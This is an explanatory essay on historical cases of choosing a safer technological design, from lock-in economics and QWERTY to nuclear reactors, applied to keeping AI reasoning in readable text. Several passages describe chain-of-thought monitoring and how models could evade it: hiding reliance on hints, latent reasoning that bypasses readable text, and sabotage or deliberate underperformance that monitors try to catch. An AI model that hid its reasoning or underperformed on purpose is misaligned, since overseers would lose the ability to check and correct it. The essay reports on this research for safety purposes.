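# Historical precedents for deliberately choosing a technological design path, and what they suggest for AI

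## What it means to choose a design path, and which choice AI presents

Most technologies can take more than one form, and one form usually comes to dominate, often without anyone intending it. Petroleum products, for example, displaced whale oil in lamps because they were cheap and plentiful. At other times people choose deliberately, as when governments agreed by treaty to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and makers of refrigerators and spray cans switched to substitutes. The history of such decisions is now relevant to artificial intelligence. The leading AI systems of 2026 do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, and some researchers want developers to keep it that way, even if another design turns out to be cheaper or more capable.

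A design path is a line of development built on one basic design. Gas hobs and induction hobs are rival design paths for the same job. The safer path often carries a cost penalty, the money or performance people give up by choosing it over its best rival. For example, a fire door costs more than an ordinary door and is heavier to push.

Governments can write a preference for safety into law in several ways, as fire rules for a block of flats illustrate. A design rule requires or forbids a particular design or device, such as by requiring a smoke alarm in every flat. A performance rule requires a result but lets the builder choose the means. For example, everyone must be able to get out within three minutes, but the architect may arrange the stairs and doors in any way that achieves this. A duty to assess requires the builder to study a safer design but not to adopt it, so a builder who leaves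 out a sprinkler system must still price one and write down the reasons for omitting it. An inspector can check for a smoke alarm by looking, but testing the three-minute limit takes a drill, and a written assessment may be careful work or a formality.

### Speeding up the safer technology

Preferring a safer design is one form of differential technology development, a more general idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in a 2002 paper on existential risks. Bostrom thought it would be extremely hard to enforce a complete ban on a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore argued that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies.

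Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, sorts risk-reducing technologies by how they work. Safety technologies modify the hazardous thing, as carbon capture does to a coal-fired power station. Defensive technologies, in which Sandberg includes seat belts and airbags, limit the harm without changing the basic machine. Substitute technologies deliver the same benefit with less risk, as the replacements for ozone-depleting gases did, and choosing a design path for safety's sake means choosing one of these.

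One argument for choosing a design path early is that protection added late tends to be weak. Sandberg's example is the coded lock for nuclear weapons, introduced in the 1960s. The military resented the locks, installation lagged for years, and officers may have set the codes to all zeros. But choosing early is also hard. Sandberg cites David Collingridge's point that few people are aware of a technology when it is easiest to steer.

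The cost penalty can also change after the choice, so a penalty measured at the start may be a poor guide to the penalty ten years later. Clean energy was an uncompetitive substitute at first, but each doubling of the total volume of solar panels shipped has cut the price of a panel by about 20 percent. Economists call it increasing returns when a design becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, and lock-in when a design stays dominant because switching has become too costly, whether or not it is the best.

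Sandberg discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could give them, unless research more or less stops. If that is even roughly right, choosing a path changes the order of events and gives people more time, but the rejected design remains available to anyone who wants it later. Sandberg's survey of past bans is a little more encouraging. Bans have tended to work where the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where a single authority decides and enforces. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has held up well, and interest in such weapons seems low. Bans have tended to fail where the technology is cheap and easy to hide, where the incentives to get it are strong, or where many parties have a say.

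### How developers build today's leading systems

An AI paradigm is the broad way developers build and train the leading systems at a given time. In the current one, the language-model paradigm, developers first train a neural network (a very large web of adjustable numbers arranged in layers) to predict human text, and often images and sound, from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this "pre-training" takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with a broad grasp of what people have written.

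The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for some outputs and penalises it for others, using either people's judgements or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of mathematics is correct. More recently, developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube" and then defends that answer. A reasoning model works through the lines, lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, and correctly picks coffee as the best fit for "morning light".

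A model's written reasoning is more than a display because of how the transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading models, works. A transformer passes each word or piece of a word in its input up through a stack of layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) explains that a result computed high in the stack can reach the lower layers again only after the model has written a word, which then goes in at the bottom with the rest of the text. A long calculation in which each step depends on the one before must therefore pass through the written words at some point. A model's opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation steps it can perform without passing through readable text. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers limits this depth.

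### The alternatives

On one rival path, AI would no longer learn mainly from human text. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict agents that reach superhuman ability by learning predominantly from experience, that is, from acting and seeing what follows. In a lecture reported by Physics World, David Silver said that today's AI learns like a student cramming for an exam, while the new kind would learn like a baby exploring its world. Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, was worth $5 billion by September 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, and it hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. An agent that learned mostly from reward would have little reason to think in any human language. This path is not sharply separate from the present paradigm, however, since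 language models now get a good deal of reinforcement learning too. Korbak warns that more of it may cause their chains of thought to move away from legible English.

Other developers could still train models on text but stop having them write out their reasoning. In latent reasoning, also called neuralese, the model carries its intermediate steps in its internal numbers. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes this as giving up a readable chain of reasoning for efficiency. Some of the reasoning may still be recoverable, though not as simply as by reading it. The paper cites an experiment in which Ramjee examined the internal states of a latent-reasoning model with a planted fault and detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked fine. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could partly reconstruct the intermediate steps of such models in mathematics.

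Recurrent depth lies between the ordinary transformer and full latent reasoning. A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, still writes words, but it runs the same layers several times before producing each one. If $L_{\text{fixed}}$ layers run once and $L_{\text{loop}}$ layers run $T$ times, the effective depth is $L_{\text{fixed}} + T \times L_{\text{loop}}$. One version of Ouro, a small looped model from ByteDance, runs all 48 of its layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Looping raises the opaque serial depth accordingly, without making the model larger.

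It is an open question whether this makes the written reasoning less informative. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tried to measure this in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. In five of their eight tasks, they gave a model questions along with a "user's guess" that was the correct answer. In the harder versions, they also told the model to hide its reliance on the guess. A second AI read the chain of thought and judged whether the model had admitted using the guess. The score compares how often this monitor caught the reliance with the minimum share of cases in which the guess must have changed the model's answer. When they raised the number of loops in the smaller Ouro model from four to eight, the score fell from 77.9 to 41.8 percent on logic questions and from 40.8 to 23.6 percent on science questions. It fell less on engineering questions, and on the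 other five tasks the written reasoning stayed about as revealing. Looped models as a group did no worse than ordinary models of similar size or depth. These are small models, and only one family allowed the controlled test, so the result is weak evidence about what looping would do in a system many times larger.

Frontier AI still follows the language-model paradigm. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that nobody has confirmed that any frontier model uses latent reasoning, but adds that developers may have competitive reasons to remove the bottleneck of natural language. Not everyone inside the laboratories treats the present design as final. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, lists "technological paradigm shifts" as one of four pathways from AI of general human-like ability to superintelligence.

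### Why some researchers prefer the present paradigm

Korbak recalls that ten years earlier researchers expected capable agents to be black boxes, reasoning in "high dimensional vector spaces". Overseers would have seen what such agents did, but not their goals or plans. "But we were lucky," Korbak told the audience, because the agents that arrived reason in language before they act. An overseer, usually another AI system, can read the chain of thought and raise an alarm at signs of sabotage or deliberate underperformance in a test. Monitorability is the extent to which an overseer can tell in this way what a model is doing and why. Korbak expects it to hold up on hard tasks because the transformer has to write down its reasoning. Habit also helps, since models told to keep something out of their chain of thought often fail to do so. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper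 by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, makes the same case in more detail.

*The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds reasons unrelated to monitoring. Language models learn to talk and absorb much about human values long before they are capable enough to threaten human control. Trainers can ask a half-trained model whether the training is giving it bad drives. And because progress depends on enormous amounts of computing power, fewer competitors can take part than if a clever algorithm were enough. The post presents no experiments to support these arguments, and the most speculative is the suggestion that a model would answer honestly about its drives.

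Others think the advantage is smaller than it looks. One reply to the post objects that neural networks are unusually opaque, and that engineers could have analysed older AI's hand-written symbolic programs much more easily. Korbak and colleagues themselves concede that a model may do its harmful reasoning internally while writing something innocent, and that firm commitments to protect today's chains of thought could rule out training methods that would make models safer.

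### Choosing the path and keeping to it

Readable reasoning may so far have been a lucky accident for safety. Developers trained models to write out their steps because doing so improved the models' performance in mathematics and programming, and it also gave overseers something to read at no extra cost. Developers would be making a deliberate choice only once they used the readable design even though it cost more.

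Could a government, a group of firms or a large buyer choose one kind of AI on safety grounds, and could that choice last once a rival design offered more at a lower price? The answers may well differ. Sandberg points out that a safer technology can get started even if most funders misjudge it, because one willing funder is enough. But keeping a whole industry away from a riskier technology requires everyone to cooperate, and the more actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them won't. Davies and Bearman see this difficulty among the American AI developers. Most appear to think monitorability is important, but each may hesitate to accept the disadvantages of preserving it without assurance that its competitors will do the same. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls preserving monitorability a core research goal and reports, in the same paragraph, that it had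 decreased.

The kinds of rule that apply to a block of flats have counterparts in AI. A ban on latent reasoning, or a ceiling on opaque serial depth, would be a design rule. A requirement that monitors catch a given share of attempted sabotage would be a performance rule, and a developer could still use neuralese if it found another way to pass. A requirement to measure monitorability before release, and to study designs that preserve more of it, would be a duty to assess. Davies and Bearman ask for less than such a duty, since their proposal would constrain only what developers report.

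Six points make the historical cases comparable with one another and with AI:

- the motive, and whether safety was the real one
- the instrument, meaning state sponsorship, a device mandate, certification, a duty to assess, a condition on funding, an international phase-out or government purchasing
- the cost penalty, and who paid it
- who could defect, whether by using the rejected design in secret, by moving abroad or by winning an exemption
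- how anyone checked compliance
- how long the choice lasted, and what ended it

Stated motives need scepticism because a public-interest argument can serve a private interest. Canada banned margarine for decades, which Sandberg attributes largely to lobbying by the dairy industry. How long a choice lasted can also mislead. A safer design may last fifty years only because nobody came up with a cheaper rival, which is weak evidence about whether people will keep to a choice under pressure. The more informative cases for AI are those in which the people who had made the choice faced a tempting alternative and had to decide again.

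## How one design comes to dominate its rivals

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the standard mathematical account of lock-in through increasing returns in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), after working out most of it in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one, as steam, electric and petrol engines competed to power the car in the 1890s. Buyers arrive one at a time, each when an old machine wears out. They cannot wait for something better, they keep what they buy, and they know what each technology offers on the day they choose. Nobody owns A or B, so no company can cut its price to win buyers early. Half the buyers, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. An outside observer knows all this but not the order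 in which buyers will arrive, which depends on what Arthur calls small events, such as whose machine breaks first.

A buyer's payoff depends partly on taste and partly on how many people already have the same technology. If $n_A$ people have bought A and $n_B$ have bought B, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S-adopter | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

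The constants $r$ and $s$ are the amounts that each earlier purchase adds, and both are positive when returns are increasing. An R-adopter gives up A when B pays more:

$$b_R + r\,n_B > a_R + r\,n_A, \quad \text{that is,} \quad n_B - n_A > \frac{a_R - b_R}{r}$$

By the same steps, an S-adopter gives up B when $n_A - n_B > (b_S - a_S)/s$.

Suppose the payoffs are in thousands of pounds, with $a_R = 10$, $b_R = 8$ and $r = 0.1$. R-adopters prefer A by 2, and each extra B adopter adds 0.1 to B's payoff for them, so they choose B once it leads by more than 20 adopters. S-adopters have the opposite tastes ($a_S = 8$, $b_S = 10$, $s = 0.1$), so they choose A once it leads by more than 20. Until either design has such a lead, A's lead rises by one whenever an R-adopter arrives and falls by one whenever an S-adopter does, like a running count of heads minus tails.

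Such a score eventually passes any fixed threshold. If indifferent buyers follow their own taste, it takes 441 buyers on average for one technology to get 21 ahead, and from then on everyone buys that one. One technology is certain to take over, but an observer cannot tell in advance which it will be. If early luck puts A ahead by 10, its chance of taking the whole market rises from 50 to 74 percent.

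Buyers can each choose sensibly and still end up with the worse technology. Suppose buyers with the same tastes choose between technologies A and B. A is worth 10 to a buyer, plus 0.1 for each earlier purchase of A, while B is worth 8, plus 0.3 for each earlier purchase of B. The first buyer picks A, which makes A more valuable to the second, so everyone picks A and B never improves. After 100 purchases, A is worth 20 to the next buyer, but B would have been worth 38 if the same 100 people had bought it instead.

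### Why acting late costs more

Suppose a government wants people to use B, perhaps because it is safer, and A leads by $d$. To persuade an R-adopter to choose B, the government must pay more than $(a_R - b_R) + rd$, which in the first example is $2 + 0.1d$, in thousands of pounds. That is £2,000 when neither design leads and £12,000 when A leads by 100. At that lead, even S-adopters, who prefer B, need more than £8,000.

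The government must also keep paying until B is far enough ahead to attract buyers without a subsidy. If it pays each buyer just enough to switch, giving B a permanent lead costs a total of about £10,500 when the two designs start level. If A starts 100 ahead, the total is about £525,000, or fifty times as much.

Arthur concluded that small subsidies achieve nothing once a technology has locked in, while large ones can drive out the incumbent. A government that wants both technologies to survive therefore has little room for error. If it has a clear favourite, it does best to support it at the outset. Expectations can strengthen lock-in, since people may buy a technology simply because they think everyone else will. An early and believable commitment by a large buyer could therefore have more effect than the purchases themselves.

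Some markets keep more than one design. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as people build more of it, because engineers use the best dam sites first, so some buyers turn to other sources. Two technologies can also share a market if the gains from wider use level off, or if each technology suits different jobs. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, coexisted into the 1920s because the mule could handle a wider range of cotton. In markets like these, a safer design can survive even if some buyers choose a rival.

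### Where increasing returns come from

A design can gain an advantage through learning, as engineers improve it by seeing how it performs in use. They did this with supersonic aircraft once the early models had flown. Scale can also help, since a railway's cost per ton of freight tends to fall as it carries more. In a network, a design becomes more valuable as others adopt it. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of track gauge, which is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting lines use the same one.

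People also invest in things that work best with one design, such as skills, spare parts and repair shops. In AI, these include chips and software tuned for transformers. Such complementary investments are central to the best-known case of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985).

Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, and Sholes spent the next six years improving the machine, rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. Its mechanics finished the layout and put all the letters of "type writer" in one row, so that a salesman could type the name quickly.

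QWERTY's lead was still tiny at the start of the 1880s, with little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States. Rival makers had already found ways to avoid jamming. The alternative "Ideal" keyboard had a main row of ten letters that could spell more than 70 percent of English words.

David thinks touch typing made QWERTY the standard. It appeared late in the 1880s, and its inventors designed it for Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Typists had reason to learn the layout that most offices owned, and as more of them learned it, offices had more reason to buy it. Few employers would pay to retrain typists who could then take the skill to another firm. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY.

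David concluded that competition had pushed the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence that a better one existed was the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He wrote that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, the gain in typing speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

On this account, the time to influence the keyboard was when a few thousand machines were in use, before anyone knew how important touch typing would be. Governments have only a short period in which to influence a design, and it comes when people know least. David later argued that this was a reason for governments to keep options open longer than impatient buyers would and use the time to learn more, instead of trying to pick the winner themselves.

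### The case against QWERTY as a market failure

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Three ergonomics studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent, compared with the 20 to 40 percent promised in Apple advertising that David had quoted. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of the argument published in Reason, they complained that people were using a false story to argue against free markets.

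Liebowitz and Margolis also divide path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of past events, into three degrees. In first-degree path dependence, the outcome is no worse than the alternatives, as when a country happens to drive on the left. In second-degree path dependence, people regret the outcome, but they chose as well as they could with what they knew. *QWERTY in the Long Run* (Langlois, 2009) explains third-degree path dependence, the serious kind, as a regrettable outcome that someone could have done something about beforehand.

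Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are very rare, because an entrepreneur who spots a large avoidable loss can make money by fixing it. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey applied the same reasoning to keyboards and asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to switch.

In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), David called this circular. McCloskey's test shows whether switching pays for one firm, given the keyboards and typists that already exist, but not whether everyone would have been better off if the industry had started differently. David argued that economists have no theoretical reason to presume that a market with increasing returns has found the best design, so those who believe it has should have to prove it. He added that comparing today's designs leaves out what people have already spent on making a poor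 one tolerable. His example was the millennium bug, which he expected to cost about 300 billion dollars to fix. He accused his critics of ideology in turn, and said that more important cases than the keyboard deserved the attention, including the light-water nuclear reactor, whose rise Robin Cowan had studied.

The critics have the stronger argument about keyboards, because an advantage of a few percent may not justify retraining. Their general argument is weaker when applied to safety. A slow keyboard hurts the typist and the employer, who can replace it. If a dangerous machine mostly hurts people who neither bought nor sold it, the owner may gain nothing by switching to a safer one, even if the total harm is large. Even then, the mistake was only second-degree if nobody could have known about the danger when the design became established.

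### The Collingridge dilemma

In the example with subsidies, £2,000 is enough to move an R-adopter when A and B are level, but nobody may know yet which of them is harmful. By the time accidents or illness have revealed that it is A, A may lead by 100 and the subsidy needed will be £12,000. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Early on, people can change a technology easily but do not know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, the technology is entrenched.

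Petrol cars, for example, beat electric cars at the start of the twentieth century. Scientists have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, yet drivers have only recently begun to switch in large numbers. Some entrenched technologies are easier to replace. Governments got the oil industry to replace leaded petrol with unleaded, even though unleaded cost more at first. Drivers could keep using the same roads and filling stations and much the same engines, whereas electric cars needed new batteries and a network of chargers.

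### When to steer and when to wait

The economist Joshua Gans examined the regulator's side of the dilemma in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), with AI in mind. His model also has two competing technologies, A and B, each better suited to half of all industries. In each of two periods, scientists choose which technology to work on, and a success raises that technology's quality by $\Delta$. Each technology has a probability $\mu$, at most one half, of harming outsiders by an amount $\delta$.

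People can discover the harm only by using the technology, and the more widely they use it without trouble, the safer it looks. If the chance of harm is 40 percent at first, it falls to 25 percent once half of all industries have used the technology without incident, and to zero once all of them have.

Gans concentrates on harms $\delta$ between $\Delta$ and $2\Delta$. A harmful technology is then worth using after two successes but not after one. If $\Delta = 10$ and $\delta = 15$, for example, the industry it suits best gets $10 - 15 = -5$ from using it after one success and $20 - 15 = 5$ after two.

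In the first period, the regulator should not interfere. Even with a 40 percent chance of harm, a new technology is worth $10 - 0.4 \times 15 = 4$ on average, and using it is the only way to find out whether it is safe. Scientists split equally between A and B, as the regulator would want.

Now suppose that only A succeeds and turns out to be harmful. The regulator could move research to B, or it could have scientists keep improving A until its benefits outweigh its harm, which Gans calls "doubling down". A second success with A would be worth 5. A first success with B, which nobody has tried, would be worth 4 if its chance of harm is 40 percent, so most scientists should stay with A. If B's chance of harm is only 20 percent, it would be worth 7, and most should move. The two choices are equally good when B's chance of harm, $\mu$, equals $(\delta - \Delta)/\delta$, which is one third in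 this example.

Gans then compares four ways to deal with a technology that has proved harmful. A ban on research does worst, because firms go on using the version they already have. A ban on use stops that but also ends the research, since nobody can profit from improving a product they cannot sell. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use, because it keeps the technology off the market only until it is good enough to justify its harm. Making firms pay for harm after it happens does at least as well as the tax, since firms using the untested technology must also allow for the chance that they will have to pay.

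This ranking depends heavily on the size of the harm. If $\delta$ is greater than $2\Delta$, no achievable improvement makes a harmful technology worth using, and the case for a ban becomes much stronger. If $\delta$ is less than $\Delta$, a ban on use is never justified. The ranking also depends on how people discover harm. If researchers can do so in the laboratory, a regulator has reason to require testing before anyone uses the technology. Liability works only if firms can pay, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Gans caps the payment at what the technology is worth, and concedes that even this is optimistic about what courts and governments can enforce.

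The assumption that most favours waiting is that firms and scientists can switch technologies between periods at no cost. A can still gain a lead in quality, but nobody has to retrain or replace equipment. In Arthur's example, the cost of switching grew fiftyfold as A pulled ahead, and costs like that give a regulator more reason to act before the evidence is complete. Gans also raises a problem of commitment. A government may want to promise never to allow a harmful technology, so that scientists work on the alternative, but then find that it cannot make firms give the technology up.

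In the case closest to a preference for AI that reasons in readable text, which Gans mentions only briefly, every industry has used A without any harm appearing, and B is untried. The regulator could then ban B in advance or tax it as if it were harmful. Gans accepts that this may be worthwhile if harm from B is likely enough or large enough, although society would lose whatever B would have added if it had been safe. The model also assumes that A must be safe if it has caused no harm so far. The record of today's language models is much weaker evidence of safety, because their readable reasoning may not reveal every danger.

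## Government sponsorship and early orders: the light-water reactor

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. In the 1950s, engineers were studying many other designs, and nobody knew which would work best. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, applied Arthur's model of increasing returns and concluded that light water won largely because the US Navy had adopted it early for submarines, and that it was probably not the best design. A government had in effect settled the design of a dangerous technology for reasons other than safety.

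### Five kinds of reactor

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split more atoms. The neutrons emerge at about 10,000 miles per second. Most reactors slow them to a few miles per second with a material called a moderator, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. A coolant carries the heat away to make steam.

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Just after shutdown, it gives off about 6 or 7 percent of full power, and it will melt if nothing cools it. Many of the safety arguments for and against each design concern this leftover heat.

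| Reactor | Moderator | Coolant | Safety argument for it | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water | Ordinary water | The same water | The chain reaction slows if the water boils away | High pressure, so a broken pipe can quickly empty the core |
| Gas-graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide or helium | Gas cannot boil, and a large mass of graphite heats up slowly | Hot graphite can burn if air gets in |
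| Heavy-water | Heavy water | Usually heavy water | A tank of cool water around the fuel channels can absorb heat | In the usual Canadian design, the chain reaction speeds up if the coolant boils |
| Sodium-cooled | Usually none | Liquid sodium | Sodium carries heat very well at low pressure | Sodium reacts with air and water |
| Molten-salt | Often graphite | Liquid salt with the fuel dissolved in it | The fuel can drain into cooled tanks | Corrosive, highly radioactive salt flows through the pipes |

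Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs very few neutrons, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium, as can a large gas-graphite reactor. Ordinary water absorbs more neutrons, so a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium, in which as much as 5 percent of the uranium is the easily split kind, compared with 0.7 percent in natural uranium.

Light-water reactors come in two main types. In a pressurised-water reactor, a pressure of about 140 atmospheres keeps the water in the core liquid, and this water heats water in a separate circuit to make steam for the turbine. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine.

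### A reactor for a submarine

The physicist Alvin Weinberg and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee suggested pressurised water for submarine reactors. The nuclear engineer Nick Touran gives two reasons in *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (2020). Neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so the reactor could be small enough to fit in a hull. Naval engineers also already knew how to handle water.

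Hyman Rickover, the naval officer in charge of the programme, developed a sodium-cooled reactor at the same time and at first preferred it, because its pumps were silent and it used heat more efficiently. But he was in a hurry, because he was convinced that whoever built nuclear engines first would rule the seas. Against Weinberg's advice, he skipped the usual small pilot reactor and had a full-size prototype built in Idaho while shipbuilders in Connecticut worked on the submarine. Everything in the prototype had to fit the submarine's hull, and at one inspection Rickover made the team remove a coffee maker because the submarine would not have one.

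The prototype reached full power in May 1953, and the submarine, USS *Nautilus*, sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. The second submarine, USS *Seawolf*, had a sodium-cooled reactor. Its steam equipment leaked, and repairs were difficult because sodium becomes highly radioactive in a reactor. The Navy eventually replaced the reactor with a pressurised-water one. By the end of 1960, according to Cowan, 13 nuclear ships were afloat and 33 more were under construction.

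The Navy also paid for much of the engineering that civilian light-water plants would need. Engineers developed sealed pumps and valves, learned to weld thick stainless-steel pipes without cracks, and tested materials under radiation. Westinghouse and General Electric, which had both built naval reactors, later sold civilian ones.

### From Shippingport to the fixed-price orders

The first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began as a reactor for an aircraft carrier. When President Eisenhower cut the carrier project, Rickover's team turned the design into a civilian plant. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that ran American nuclear research, wanted to do more research first but lost the argument. Britain and the Soviet Union were building power reactors too, and Congress did not want to fall behind. Shippingport opened in 1957 and worked well,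 but it cost about ten times as much to build as a fossil-fuel plant of the same size.

Engineers had no good evidence at the time that light water would produce the cheapest electricity. Cowan cites a 1954 comparison that put the cost at 6.4 mills (0.64 cents) per kilowatt-hour for a boiling-water reactor, 6.5 for a fast breeder, 6.8 for pressurised water and 10.3 for a sodium-graphite reactor. Its author warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of error.

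The United States then promoted its reactors in Europe. In 1958 it agreed to help Euratom, the new atomic energy community of six Western European countries, build about 1,000 megawatts of American-designed plants. France had hoped that Euratom would spread the French gas-graphite reactor, but Cowan notes that American subsidies applied only to reactor types tested in the United States. European interest in light-water reactors helped persuade American utilities that the design was good, and the utilities' orders in turn reassured the Europeans.

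Those orders came quickly after General Electric sold the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey in 1963 under a "turnkey" contract. The buyer paid a price fixed before construction, and the manufacturer bore any unexpected costs. General Electric promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60 percent below what the AEC had quoted the year before. Westinghouse offered similar contracts, and utilities bought about a dozen plants this way. *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* (Vine, 2011), written for a US commission on nuclear waste, counts 75 nuclear plants ordered within four years of the Oyster Creek announcement, most of them without a fixed price.

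Coal executives accused General Electric of selling Oyster Creek below cost. The company denied it, but the manufacturers struggled to make money on turnkey plants and soon stopped offering them. General Electric had accepted a similar risk with its Dresden plant in Illinois. One of its vice-presidents told Congress in 1956 that the company would lose "considerable sums" on the plant unless substantial business followed. Arthur's basic model leaves out this kind of pricing. A manufacturer that expects to sell dozens of plants can afford to lose money on the first few, and the lead it gains can last long after prices rise.

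Buyers also had little operating experience to guide them. In 1968, the average light-water reactor ordered was to produce 926 megawatts, while the largest that had operated for at least a year produced 200. Cowan cites an earlier study of the industry that found that many buyers had relied on manufacturers' claims of enormous savings from the next, larger generation, and that these claims proved far from true.

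### Safety measures came later

Light water did have one useful safety property from the start. In the 1950s, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory showed in experiments in Idaho that a boiling-water reactor could regulate itself, because boiling reduces the amount of moderator in the core. But this protection failed in January 1961, when a worker at SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, lifted a control rod about 20 inches instead of 4. The fuel vaporised before the water had time to boil, and the explosion killed three people.

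Engineers had also learned little from small naval reactors about the leftover heat in a very large core. As civilian plants grew in the 1960s, regulators realised that a core without cooling might melt through the containment building, and demanded stronger emergency cooling systems. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, regulators tightened the rules again, and the industry set up an institute to raise operating standards.

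The accident did not lead buyers to choose a different kind of reactor. American utility executives surveyed by an industry research institute in the early 1980s asked for safer and simpler plants and accepted that these would cost more to build. But they rejected every radical departure from proven technology. They wanted light-water reactors with passive safety systems, which rely on natural forces such as gravity instead of powered pumps. John Lindberg, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, argues that a crisis of confidence in light water is more likely to end nuclear power than to make room for another type of reactor.

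### France, Britain and Canada

For more than a decade after the Second World War, the United States kept its enrichment technology secret. Countries without enriched uranium had to start with designs that ran on natural uranium. Britain and France chose gas-graphite reactors, partly because these could also make plutonium for bombs.

In France, the atomic energy commission had developed the gas-graphite design, but the state electricity company, EDF, which had to run the plants, wanted cheaper power. EDF had experience with pressurised-water reactors from a joint plant with Belgium at Chooz, and the commission's own engineers had built one for submarines. In 1969, a few months after Charles de Gaulle resigned as president, the government gave up gas-graphite. The next year it decided to build a series of 900-megawatt pressurised-water reactors under licence from Westinghouse. The 1973 oil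 crisis sped up the programme, and EDF announced that it would build no more fossil-fuel plants. France kept its existing gas-graphite reactors running, some into the 1990s.

Britain kept to gas cooling for longer but had more trouble settling on a design. Its first nuclear power stations, called Magnox after the alloy around their fuel, were built in ever larger sizes, so Britain never got the savings of repeating one design. It then turned to the advanced gas-cooled reactor, which ran hotter. The government ordered the first such station, Dungeness B, in 1965, but it supplied no electricity until 1983. In 1974 the government picked a British heavy-water reactor for the next stations, then dropped it within four years. Britain eventually built a pressurised-water reactor, Sizewell B, which entered service in 1995. By then the advanced gas-cooled reactors were running well, and Cowan found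 that they had been more reliable than other types since the mid-1980s.

Canada stayed with heavy-water reactors. A Canadian and British team had agreed on plans for one in 1944, and Canada founded a laboratory at Chalk River that year with American support. The design that followed, called CANDU, ran on natural uranium. By 2011, Canada had 22 of these reactors, and nine more were running in Argentina, China, Romania and South Korea. India built 18 based on the same technology, though Canada had ended nuclear cooperation after India's 1974 bomb test.

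Canada held out against light water partly because it had plenty of uranium but no enrichment plant, so switching would have made it dependent on foreign fuel services. Britain and France had built enrichment plants for their weapons programmes, which made natural uranium less important to them. It also helped that a single state company, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, developed the reactor, and that its main customer, Ontario Hydro, was publicly owned too. The two planned new plants together, while in France the designer and the customer wanted different things.

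CANDU also worked well, so Canadians gave up little by keeping it. Their persistence is weak evidence that a country will keep a design when doing so means giving up a lot. Canada's commitment has since weakened. In 2025, Ontario's public power company began building a boiling-water reactor at Darlington, beside its heavy-water plant.

### Attempts to reopen the choice

Weinberg, who had helped start the light-water line, spent much of the 1960s promoting a rival, the molten-salt reactor. Oak Ridge had developed molten-salt technology for a nuclear-powered bomber, and from 1965 to 1969 it ran an 8-megawatt molten-salt reactor, which Touran says worked very well. Weinberg wanted to build a larger one that would breed its own fuel from thorium.

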